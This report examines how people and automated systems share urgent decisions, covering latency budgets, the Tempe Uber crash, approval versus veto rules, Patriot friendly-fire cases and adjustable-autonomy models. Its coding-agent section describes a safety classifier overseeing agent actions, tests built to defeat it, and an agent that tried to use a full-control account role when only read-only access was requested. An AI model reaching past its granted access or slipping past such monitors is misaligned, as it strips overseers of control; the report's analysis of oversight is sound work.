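# Sharing urgent decisions between people and AI systems: authority, timing and communication

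## Where the time goes when a person and a machine decide together

In flying, driving, emergency response, medicine and military command, a person and an automated system often have to make a decision together within seconds or minutes. A computer on an airliner detects converging traffic, and the pilot must climb or descend. A driverless taxi stops behind a fallen tree and sends a remote assistant a request to cross the centre line. These decisions are shared because the machine has part of the information, the person has part of the authority, and the outcome depends on both. In this report, "operator" means the person, whether a pilot, a driver, a remote assistant, a clinician or a commander.

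Delay matters in urgent decisions because the situation keeps changing while the person and the machine exchange messages, and a correct answer can arrive too late to use. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a research review aimed at military use, repeats five conditions that a NATO working group set for meaningful human control. The operator needs freedom of choice, the ability to affect what the system does, time to engage with it, an adequate understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict the system's behaviour. The other four conditions mean little without enough time, because nobody can understand a situation or make use of a free choice in a tenth of a second.

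### The stages and the time budget

Latency is the time from an event to the response to it. In a shared decision it builds up over eight stages:

1. Sensing: a camera, radar or other instrument registers the event.
2. Computing: software works out what the event is and whether it calls for a decision.
3. Message out: the data travels to the operator's screen or headset.
4. Noticing: the operator's attention reaches the message.
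5. Understanding: the operator works out what is happening and what will probably happen next.
6. Choosing: the operator settles on a response.
7. Message back: the response travels to the machine.
8. Action: brakes, steering or control surfaces carry it out.

If each stage waits for the one before it, the times add up. Write t₁ to t₈ for the lengths of the stages and T for the time available before the decision loses its value or harm occurs. The arrangement works only if

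t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄ + t₅ + t₆ + t₇ + t₈ ≤ T

T is the time budget, which the designer has to divide among the stages of the decision. The National Academies propose a related test for AI systems, which is to divide the time a system needs to resolve its uncertainty by the time available for the decision and keep the ratio well below 1. A ratio close to 1 would leave almost no time for the other stages.

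T depends on the kind of decision. *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) describes driving as three nested control tasks. Steering and braking happen over milliseconds to seconds, manoeuvres such as lane changes over seconds to minutes, and navigation over minutes to hours. A delay that is too long for steering may therefore be harmless for choosing an exit.

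Measurements suggest that the network (stages 3 and 7) is often not the main source of delay in remote operation, though discussion tends to begin there. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (Provost, Hawlader and colleagues, 2026) timed the machine's share of the chain in a research car steered remotely. The researchers fixed a motion sensor to each of the two steering wheels, placed a small lamp in front of the car's camera and a light detector on the remote screen, and synchronised the clocks by GPS. Over a commercial 5G network, the picture took an average of 193 milliseconds (ms) to reach the screen and the steering command took 306 ms to turn the wheel in the car, about half a second in all. The network accounted for roughly 15 ms of the video delay and 10 ms of the command delay, together a twentieth of the total. The camera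 took about 120 ms and the steering mechanism about 270 ms, although the researchers obtained those two figures by subtracting everything they could time from the total.

That half-second doesn't include any time for a person to think, so the following example adds it. Suppose a car travels at a constant 50 km/h, or 13.9 m each second. Its software needs 0.2 s to detect a problem, a message takes 0.15 s each way (about the median that Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives for the company's driverless taxis and their US-based assistants), and the operator needs 3 s to notice, understand and choose.

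| Stage | Time | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 0.20 s | 2.8 m |
| Message out | 0.15 s | 2.1 m |
| Noticing, understanding, choosing | 3.00 s | 41.7 m |
| Message back | 0.15 s | 2.1 m |
| Total | 3.50 s | 48.6 m |

The car travels about 49 m before it responds, and network delay accounts for about 4 m of that. An operator who answers a third of a second sooner saves more distance than eliminating the network delay would. Firm braking at 7 m/s² then takes about another 14 m to stop the car, so the obstacle has to be at least 62 m away when the car's sensors detect it.

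### Average and worst-case latency

These are all typical values, which are not enough for planning. Average latency is the mean delay over many decisions, while worst-case latency is the longest delay a system must be designed to handle. Engineers often use a high percentile instead of the worst case. If the 99th percentile is 400 ms, one message in a hundred takes longer than that, and someone has to decide whether that is rare enough.

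Belogolovy, Dasalukunte and colleagues (2022), in *Low latency communication over commercially available LTE and remote driving*, listed low and high values for each source of video delay in remote driving, which add up to totals of 88 and 496 ms. Capture and display hardly vary. Compressing the video takes between 17 and 120 ms, and the one-way trip over the mobile network and the internet takes between 10 and 300 ms, so the network accounts for about 70 per cent of the spread. The small network delays in the experiment by Provost and colleagues came from a parked car with good reception, which is close to the best case. *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (2025), a study on live networks in a city, found that streaming one camera was feasible in most scenarios, but that the slowest deliveries still raised safety concerns because they could coincide with an emergency.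 *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, gives May Mobility's own figures as an average delay of 100 to 140 ms and a worst case of 500 ms.

Hardware can also cause occasional delays. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) describes an earlier trial of the Luxembourg research car in which the lag between a steering command and the car's response was usually low but reached 750 ms. The researchers judged the system safe only below 20 km/h.

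Longer chains are more likely to contain a late stage. If each of eight stages independently runs late once in a hundred times, about 8 per cent of decisions contain at least one late stage (1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.077). Adding up the worst-case time for every stage gives a safe but pessimistic plan, since the stages will seldom all go wrong at once. The plan is less pessimistic when one cause slows several stages. For instance, heavy traffic can both crowd the scene that the software must interpret and fill the operator's queue of requests.

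### In the loop, on the loop, and out of it

The time a person takes to think varies more than any other step in the chain, and it depends heavily on what the operator was doing before the message came. People usually describe the operator's involvement in terms of a loop, a word from control engineering, where sensors feed a controller, the controller drives the machinery, and the sensors register the result. Merat and colleagues trace one of the earliest uses of "out of the loop" to a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control. Their definitions, developed with researchers and carmakers from three continents, depend on whether the driver physically controls the car and whether the driver monitors the situation. A driver who does both is in the loop, one who only monitors is on the loop, and one who does not monitor is out of the loop, even with both hands on the wheel. Merat and colleagues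 treat these as points on a continuum.

Others use the same words differently. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing* that in much writing on military and aviation systems, a human "on the loop" can intervene but does not have to. That definition describes how authority is allocated, whereas the driving definition describes a state of attention. The difference matters in practice because an organisation can put an operator on the loop by written procedure while the operator is in fact out of the loop.

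Wilson and colleagues would like writers to drop the "loop" metaphor for most decision systems, since a program that sorts loan applications or patients has no real return path. The objection is weaker for cars and aircraft, which are control loops. The distinction Wilson and colleagues draw between an information loop and a control loop is still useful. A colleague who keeps someone "in the loop" sends news and expects no action, whereas a control loop cannot continue without its return signal. A message that only informs can therefore travel while the machine acts, without delaying it, but a request for a decision blocks the action until the answer comes.

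An operator out of the loop lacks situation awareness, which means perceiving the relevant things in the surroundings, understanding what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. Experimenters often test it by freezing a task and questioning the operator about the present and the near future. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) describes this method and investigates a less disruptive alternative. The National Academies give three reasons why operators lose situation awareness under automation: people are poor at watching for rare events, particularly in a system they trust; automated systems often show little of what they are doing; and a person with less to do becomes less engaged. Their review also describes what Mica Endsley, a researcher on situation awareness, named the automation conundrum. The more functions a machine takes over, and the more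 reliably it performs them, the less likely its overseer is to be ready when it fails.

The 3 s in the example therefore grows with the machine's success. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) collects similar accounts from software developers who oversee AI coding agents and have become so detached from the code they review that they struggle to find and fix even simple faults. A quick reaction also doesn't prove that awareness has returned. According to *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026), studies of drivers taking back control show that a fast first touch of the wheel or pedals can be followed by poorer steering and speed control.

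In a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, the time available to react ran out almost stage by stage. An automated car that Uber was testing at night, with one operator in the driver's seat, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's records. Radar first detected her 5.6 s before impact. Over the next four seconds, the software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each change discarded the record of her movement, so the software predicted that she would stand still or travel along the neighbouring lane. It did not place her fully in the car's path and register an emergency until 1.2 s before impact.

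By then, the car could avoid the pedestrian only by braking harder than the 7 m/s² its design allowed. At 43 mph, it needed about 27 m to stop at that limit and had roughly 22 m left. The software then held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard, unless the operator took over first. Uber had built in this pause because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator got no alert when the pause began. The alarm sounded when it ended, 0.2 s before impact. She had been looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, and looked up about a second before the collision. She took hold of the wheel 0.02 s before impact.

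Sensing and computing took 4.4 of the 5.6 seconds and the pause took another second, which left the operator a fifth of a second to notice, understand, choose and act. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* identifies the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and lists Uber's weak oversight of its operators and its lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors. Both findings seem right. She had spent 34 per cent of the driving time looking down, but the design also relied on her as the main safeguard in an emergency and gave her no warning for most of the time it lasted.

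### Three ways to save time

If the stages together take longer than T, a designer can shorten a stage, run stages in parallel, or let the action go ahead without waiting for a stage to finish.

Reducing delay helps only in the parts of the process that take up most of the time. In the Luxembourg car, these are the camera and the steering mechanism. In the car at 50 km/h, it is the operator, who may respond sooner with a clearer display or an earlier warning. Pressing people to hurry is riskier, because the takeover studies found that fast responses can be poor.

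When two stages run side by side, only the longer one counts towards the total. Belogolovy and colleagues did this inside a video link. They cut each camera frame into six slices and gave them alternately to two encoders, so that one encoder compressed a slice while the sensor was still delivering the next. Capture and compression together then took about 8 ms, against at least 34 ms when the encoder has to wait for whole frames. A car can likewise brake while its operator thinks. If the car at 50 km/h begins to brake gently, at 2 m/s², as soon as it sends its question, it will have slowed to about 26 km/h when the answer arrives 3.3 s later. It can then stop within 42 m of the point of detection instead of 62 m, and the operator has had just as long to think. In Tempe, the one-second check and the operator's reaction could also have overlapped. An alarm at the start of the pause would have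 given her 1.2 s, which is still short, instead of 0.2 s.

Not waiting for the operator's answer saves the most time. The car in the example then stops in about 17 m. Some US fighter aircraft carry a system that takes over the flight controls when it detects an imminent collision with the ground, and the National Academies note that it has saved lives but may make pilots complacent. They also accept that a machine may have to act first where there is too little time for a person to act, as in cyber defence. The operator can still exercise judgement by giving permission in advance or through a right to veto. However, the system loses a check on false alarms at the moment of action, and false alarms had worried Uber. After the crash, the company changed its software so that the car brakes as hard as its limits allow without waiting for the operator, even when braking can only soften a collision.

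## Approval, veto and advance permission

Designers usually decide long before an emergency whether a machine will wait for its operator, and they can choose among three rules. Under an approval rule, the machine acts only after the operator says yes. Under a veto rule, it announces an action and carries it out unless the operator objects within a set time. With advance permission, the operator authorises a class of actions beforehand, within stated limits, and the machine then takes them without asking. Researchers who work on uncrewed aircraft call the approval rule "management by consent" and the veto rule "management by exception".

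### How each rule works

Under the approval rule, the driverless taxi that has stopped behind a fallen tree sends the remote assistant a picture of the road and its planned path across the centre line, and asks for approval. The assistant has to look, judge and press a button. Without an answer, the taxi stays where it is. The delay between request and answer is 3.3 s with the figures used earlier, plus any time the request waits while the assistant deals with another car. That wait has no upper limit, so an approval rule is safe only where doing nothing is safe. A taxi standing in a quiet street loses a few minutes, but a car that needed approval for emergency braking would hit the obstacle whenever its operator was slow. The rule also fails, less visibly, when people who receive many harmless requests start to approve them without reading them.

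Under the veto rule, the taxi sends a notice that it will cross in, say, ten seconds. The assistant has to do something only to prevent it, and silence means yes. The delay equals the length of the window, so the designer knows the worst-case latency in advance, however slow the operator is. But an objection counts only if it arrives before the window closes:

message out + noticing, understanding and choosing + message back ≤ length of the window

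With the same figures, a three-second window would close too early even for a typical assistant. Silence is also hard to interpret, because the assistant may agree, be looking at another screen, have never received the notice, or not know that the system is in a mode where silence counts as consent. The machine acts in all four cases. If the window opens only once the assistant's screen confirms that it has displayed the notice, the machine no longer acts when the message is lost, but it still acts when the assistant is distracted.

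With advance permission, the operator authorises an action before it is needed. Before the taxi leaves the depot, the assistant or a safety manager allows it to cross the centre line until the end of the shift, at up to 15 km/h, in daylight and with a clear view of 100 m. When the taxi meets the tree, its software checks those limits, steers round the tree and reports afterwards. Nobody has been asked a question, so silence neither permits nor forbids the action, and the only added delay is the software's check. The weakness is that a person has authorised the action without seeing the case. The limits may be too wide, or conditions may have changed since somebody set them. The software may also misjudge whether the case falls within them, for example when dirt on a camera hides an oncoming car and the road looks clear.

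### Levels of automation

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, working at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on undersea robots, drew up a ten-level scale of how a person and a computer can divide a decision. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a revised version in 2000, which most later writers use. In paraphrase, it runs:

1. The computer gives no help.
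2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. It acts and then always informs the person.
8. It acts and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts and informs the person only if its own program calls for that.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

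Approval is level 5 and veto is level 6. In the 1978 wording of level 6, the computer informs the person in plenty of time to stop the action, whereas in the 2000 version the person has a restricted time to do so. Under the 1978 wording, a three-second window too short for anyone to use would not count as level 6.

The scale has no separate level for advance permission. A machine acting on advance permission looks like level 7 or higher when it acts, but so does a machine that nobody has authorised to do anything in particular. The scale records who acts at that moment and leaves out what a person agreed to earlier, within what limits and until when.

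Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also divided the work into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and gave each its own level of automation. An air-defence system, for instance, can identify aircraft almost entirely by software and still need a person's approval to fire. The person approving usually relies on the software's identification and may have no independent way to check it.

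Neither scheme deals with time. Working with a level 6 system is very different when the veto window is three seconds rather than three minutes, and level 5 does not specify what happens if no answer comes. A higher level also does not always mean a faster decision. If an operator approves a request in two seconds, the action starts sooner than it would after a ten-second veto window. Both schemes also describe one person making one decision, while the same operator often receives requests from many machines.

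### Why approval slows as requests multiply

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how the delay grows. Suppose that requests reach one operator at random moments, at an average rate of λ per minute, and that an answer takes S minutes on average, with many short answers and a few long ones. The operator is busy for a share ρ = λS of the time. In the standard model of a queue with a single server, where answer times follow an exponential distribution, the mean wait before an answer begins is

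wait = ρS / (1 − ρ)

For answers that average 30 seconds, the model gives these waits:

| Requests per minute | Share of time busy | Mean wait before the answer begins | One request in 20 waits longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 30 s | 2.3 min |
| 1.6 | 80% | 2 min | 6.9 min |
| 1.8 | 90% | 4.5 min | 14.4 min |
| 2.0 | 100% | grows without limit | grows without limit |

The number of requests less than doubles between the first row and the third, but the mean wait becomes nine times as long. At 1.6 requests a minute, the operator still has an average of 12 free seconds a minute, but this time falls in quiet spells and can't be saved for the next burst. If every answer took exactly 30 s, the mean waits would be half as long, so a few awkward cases add disproportionately to the wait. Real waits may well be longer than the model's, since one storm or road closure can make many machines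 ask at once.

A veto rule lets the machines act without waiting for approval, but the operator still has to read the notices. Suppose 1.6 notices arrive each minute, each takes 30 seconds to read properly and allows 30 seconds for an objection, and the operator skips any notice whose window has closed. In the same model, about 28 per cent of the actions would go ahead before the operator started to read their notices. In the system's log, these would look the same as actions that the operator had read and accepted.

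Advance permission removes requests from the queue. If it covers three-quarters of the 1.6 requests a minute, the mean wait for the rest falls from two minutes to 7.5 seconds. The 7.5-second figure is somewhat low, because the remaining requests will tend to be the difficult ones. If each takes a minute to answer, the mean wait is 40 seconds.

### How many machines one operator can supervise

Robotics researchers approach the same problem from the other side and estimate how many machines one operator can run, a number they call fan-out. The estimate needs two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine performs acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to set it going again. The simplest formula is

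fan-out = NT / IT + 1

If each machine can work alone for 120 s and then needs 30 s of attention, one operator can manage five machines (a fan-out of 5), because the operator has time to serve four others while one works alone.

Five machines would keep this operator busy every second, which works only if they need attention strictly in turn. If the neglect and interaction times vary randomly around the same averages, a queueing model for a fixed group of five machines gives a mean wait of about 37 s each time a machine needs help. The simple formula therefore gives an upper limit on the number of machines, and it assumes that a machine can wait safely while the operator is busy.

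*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, an analysis of uncrewed aerial vehicles (UAVs), corrects the formula by adding waiting time (WT) to the interaction time:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

Vehicles wait while the operator reorients from one vehicle to another, while they are in the queue, and while the operator has not noticed that they need help, which is called lost situation awareness. If these waits add 30 s in the example, the fan-out drops from 5 to 3. In the paper's simulation, waiting times lowered the predicted number of vehicles by up to 67 per cent, mainly because of lost situation awareness. Management by exception should shorten the queue, since the operator no longer has to approve each step. Even then, lost awareness alone lowered the prediction by 36 per cent, enough to reduce ten vehicles to six. The operator must still notice the exceptions,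 and the veto rule does little to help with that.

### Experiments that compared approval with veto

Ruff and colleagues tested the two rules in an experiment published in 2002. Twelve people supervised one, two or four simulated uncrewed aircraft in a search for targets, using manual control, management by consent and management by exception. The computer's advice was always right for some participants and right 95 per cent of the time for the others, and the researchers did not tell them which they had. Management by consent had clear performance advantages over both alternatives. Manual control leaves all the work to the operator, and management by exception, the veto rule, lets a bad suggestion through if the operator misses it.

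In a later experiment at MIT, one operator managed four highly autonomous aircraft that had to destroy a set list of targets within a time limit. The researchers varied how often the plan changed and compared four levels of automated help, the highest of which was management by exception. That level gave the best performance on several measures, but it also led to more catastrophic errors, in which an aircraft destroyed a friendly target. Operators who used it showed signs of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without enough checking. At a middle level, operators received explicit recommendations and could negotiate new arrival times, but they became absorbed in perfecting the whole schedule when they should have dealt with the next few minutes.

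The two experiments used different tasks and scores, and a sample of twelve is small, so they can't show that either rule is better in general. Their results are compatible, though. A veto rule improves the average score if delay causes most of the losses, and a few severe errors hardly change that average. The choice between the rules depends on how much each kind of loss matters. Suppose 1 proposed action in 100 is wrong, and an approval rule stops 80 per cent of the wrong ones while a veto rule stops 50 per cent. In 1,000 decisions, the approval rule then prevents three more wrong actions than the veto rule. Approval is the worse choice if 1,000 delayed decisions do more harm than three wrong turns by a delivery robot, and the better choice if each error could kill someone and a few seconds' delay does little harm.

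This calculation assumes that people who must say yes look more carefully than people who may say no. That assumption does not always hold.

### The Patriot cases of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system can operate by approval or by veto. Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who worked with the system for more than 35 years, describes both modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only after an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

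Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down ballistic missiles in a nuclear war. Patriot had to work at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and the risk of mistaken identity is much greater. The Army first instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, ballistic missiles left too little time for a person to take part in each step, so crews switched to automatic, and the Army considered the results a success. It then shortened training and staffed the system with less experienced crews.

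In the Iraq war of 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly jets. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the software classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters. Its criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not only those Iraq was likely to have. The battery sent an electronic identification query and got no answer, probably because of a power fault in the aircraft's equipment. Part of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. They had about a minute to decide, and FlightGlobal reports that they were monitoring up to 50 tracks. They fired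 on the Tornado and killed both airmen aboard.

The British summary describes the crew launching the missile but does not give the operating mode, so the loss of the Tornado is not a clear failure of a veto rule. The crew may well have had to approve the launch. But they had little independent information to consider in the minute available, and they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry thought that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had held their fire.

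The second loss, of a US Navy F-18, is a much clearer example. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before each shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. This in effect added an approval step to a veto rule. Then electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending this as preparation. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the order removed the only thing preventing a launch, and the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, so the interceptor's seeker found the F-18 instead, and the interceptor destroyed it.

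The director either didn't know about the mode or had forgotten it under pressure. The system would go ahead unless he objected, and he didn't realize that he had to. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley considers that unfair, and his reasoning is persuasive. The crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and Hawley doubts that they even knew they had engaged an F-18.

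Treating silence as consent was also risky because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, compared with about 41,000 coalition flights. If the software mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be false. The board described the operating procedure as largely automatic, suited to a heavy missile attack but poorly suited to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

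After a Patriot shot down the F-18, the Air Force immediately imposed a stricter rule that barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers authorised the shot. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before controllers can give that approval. The rule prevented further friendly fire largely by taking Patriot out of the war, and it went untested because no more missiles came. Hawley still supports a high level of automation for massed missile attacks, which would overwhelm people who had to handle every engagement. *Patriot Wars* objects to using the same mode where most of what the radar detects is friendly and crews have neither the time nor the expertise to intervene.

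### Approval requests from software agents

Coding agents, AI programs that write software and run commands on a computer, have made approval requests a routine part of office work. Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked by default before every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that users therefore could not start a large task and walk away. Repeated prompts also led to what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

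Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. They refused about 17 per cent of such commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

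Anthropic put the same commands through auto mode, in which a second AI program, a classifier, checks each action before it runs. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent. The testers stopped only six that it let through. Together, the two checks would have caught 943, so adding the human check would have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point.

These results favour a product that Anthropic sells, and paid testers may be less careful with a practice project than engineers are with their own systems. The company also has some evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. However, an AI model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect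 who uses which setting. The experiment is stronger evidence because the same kind of person was reading the same kind of prompt, so differences between people or prompts are unlikely to explain the fall from 17 to 5 per cent.

By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had already replaced some approvals with advance permission by writing a rule that let certain commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. Auto mode ignores rules that broad but keeps narrower ones. It is also a form of advance permission, with a classifier that judges whether each action stays within the limits. In one case inside Anthropic, an engineer asked for read-only access to billing data, and the classifier stopped the agent when it tried to use a role with full control of the account. After three blocked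 actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the system returns to asking the user.

Even after improvements, the classifier missed 7 per cent of attacks in tests that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, had designed to defeat it, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People do seem to give some requests more thought. Users rejected 39 per cent of the whole plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3 per cent of the individual prompts. The gap doesn't measure attention alone, because a plan gives people more to disagree with, including matters of taste. It still supports asking for approval once, at the level of detail where the operator has an opinion, and covering the small steps with a limited permission.

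### What the rules on human oversight require

The US military's policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. It requires weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't require human approval for every shot. A 2018 US government paper explained that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, situations and even functions of the same weapon, and that human judgement doesn't have to mean manual control.

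The directive's categories roughly match the three rules. Semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets that a person has selected. Operator-supervised weapons can choose targets, but a person can watch and halt them. Once activated, other autonomous weapons select and engage targets without further human action. The limits are the important part of advance permission. The directive requires testing to show that a weapon keeps its engagements within a time and an area consistent with the commander's intentions. A weapon that can't do so must stop or request further input. Senior officials have to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

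Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the new version of the directive keeps the old version's ambiguous phrase about appropriate judgement instead of clarifying it. Experience with Patriot gives this criticism some support. The system had long been subject to a similar requirement, "positive human control", which Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined. In practice, having a person at the console was enough to satisfy it. The directive requires more than that, including training and displays that trained operators can readily understand, but it sets no minimum time for the operator to think.

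The European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee the AI systems it classes as high-risk while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for faults, interpret its output, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop it in a safe state, for example with a stop button. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

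Article 14 of the EU AI Act largely leaves open the choice among approval, veto and advance permission. A stop button is a form of veto, and it works only if the operator is watching and has time to press it. The article requires approval in one case, when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Nobody may act on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. This double check is not required in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

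None of this applied yet in December 2026. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include software that prioritises emergency calls, but an amendment published in July 2026 postponed it. According to Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's federation, the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems embedded in products. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision. Aircraft and cars come under their own EU safety legislation, so Article 14 does not bind their makers directly, but the Commission must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules for them.

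## Asking a person with a time limit

A designer can keep an approval rule from stalling the machine by setting a time limit for the operator's answer and choosing a fallback action for the machine to take if no answer arrives in time. A veto rule also lets the machine act if the operator says nothing, but under that rule the operator already knows what the machine will do. With a time limit, the machine asks first and decides for itself only if nobody answers. Too short a limit leaves the machine making decisions that the operator would have made better, while too long a limit causes delay whose harm outweighs the benefit of a better decision.

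*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) presents a mathematical model of this trade-off. The paper, first published in 2002, came out of a project in which software agents managed a research group's meetings. It belongs to the field of adjustable autonomy, which studies systems that hand decisions to people and take them back as circumstances change. Most earlier systems in the field chose only once, either to act or to ask the operator and wait. Scerri and colleagues instead had the machine follow a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of who decides, for how long, and who decides next if no answer comes.

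In the paper's notation, a strategy is a string of letters. H stands for the human operator, A for the agent (the machine), and a number in brackets for a time limit, which is in minutes in the paper's examples. H(5)A therefore means "ask the operator, wait up to five minutes, then let the machine decide". A plain approval rule is H, and a machine that never asks is A. The letter D stands for an action that buys time, such as postponing a meeting. In the strategy ADH, the machine tries to decide, postpones the deadline if it can't decide in time, and then asks the operator. Other people or programs that could make the decision get their own letters, so the number of possible strategies grows quickly. Three possible deciders and four steps allow 81 sequences, not counting different time limits.

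### Four ingredients and one equation

The model compares strategies by their expected utility, the average benefit they would bring over many similar decisions. It needs four ingredients:

- The quality of each party's decision, meaning the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. A machine that is nearly always right can still have low quality if its rare mistakes are disastrous.
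- The probability that the operator answers at each moment after the question.
- The cost of waiting, which depends on how long the decision has been open. Scerri and colleagues assume that this cost never falls, and that it stops rising at some final deadline.
- The actions that buy time, each with a price and a value, which is the amount of time it buys.

For the strategy "ask, then act", write L for the time limit, q for the quality of the operator's decision and m for that of the machine's. W(t) is the cost of having waited until time t, p(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t, and s(L) is the chance that no answer has come by L. The expected utility is

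EU = ∫₀ᴸ p(t) [q − W(t)] dt + s(L) [m − W(L)]

The integral covers the cases in which the operator answers in time. For each possible moment of answering, it weights the quality of the answer, minus the loss from waiting, by the chance of an answer at that moment. The other term covers the cases in which the operator hasn't answered by the limit L and the machine decides. The wait is then wasted, since the machine could have made the same decision at the start.

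### When to take the decision back

To find the best limit, compare stopping at L with waiting a very short time dt longer. The extra time matters only if the operator has not answered yet. In that case an answer arrives within it with probability r·dt, where r is the response rate, and the decision improves by q − m. Meanwhile the waiting cost rises by W′(L)·dt, where W′ is the speed at which the cost is growing. Waiting is worthwhile while the expected gain exceeds the added cost, so the machine should take the decision back once the cost has accelerated to the point where

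W′(L) = r (q − m)

Scerri and colleagues recommend differentiating the equation for expected utility, which gives the same rule. The rule assumes that the machine's decision does not improve with time. If the machine is still gathering data while it waits, the rate at which m improves also belongs on the right-hand side, and the time limit becomes longer.

Suppose a right decision earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 70. The operator is always right, so q = 10. The machine is right 95 times in 100, so m = 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 70 = 6. The operator answers at a constant rate, taking 10 s on average, so r = 0.1 per second. Waiting t seconds loses 0.02t² points, which is 2 points after 10 s and 18 points after 30 s. At a time limit of L seconds, this loss is growing by 0.04L points per second, while r(q − m) is 0.4 points per second. The two rates are equal when L is 10 s.

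| Time limit | Operator answers in time | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s (act at once) | 0% | 6.0 |
| 5 s | 39% | 7.2 |
| 10 s | 63% | 7.5 |
| 20 s | 86% | 7.1 |
| 30 s | 95% | 6.6 |
| None (wait indefinitely) | 100% | 6.0 |

Acting at once and waiting indefinitely both score 6. Waiting indefinitely always gets the operator's perfect answer, but a few very slow answers raise the average penalty for waiting to 4 points. A limit of 10 s cuts off those slow cases and still gets an answer from the operator 63 per cent of the time. The exact limit matters little, since any limit between 5 and 20 s scores at least 7.

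A slower operator should get a shorter limit, because each second of waiting is less likely to bring an answer. If the average response time is 20 s, the best limit drops to 5 s and scores 6.5. A limit set for an expected average of 10 s would still score 6.1, while having no limit would score −6. A rough time limit therefore protects the system from a bad estimate of how quickly people answer, and it lowers the score only slightly when they answer faster than expected. If the average is 5 s, a 10-second limit scores 8.9 and the best one 9.0.

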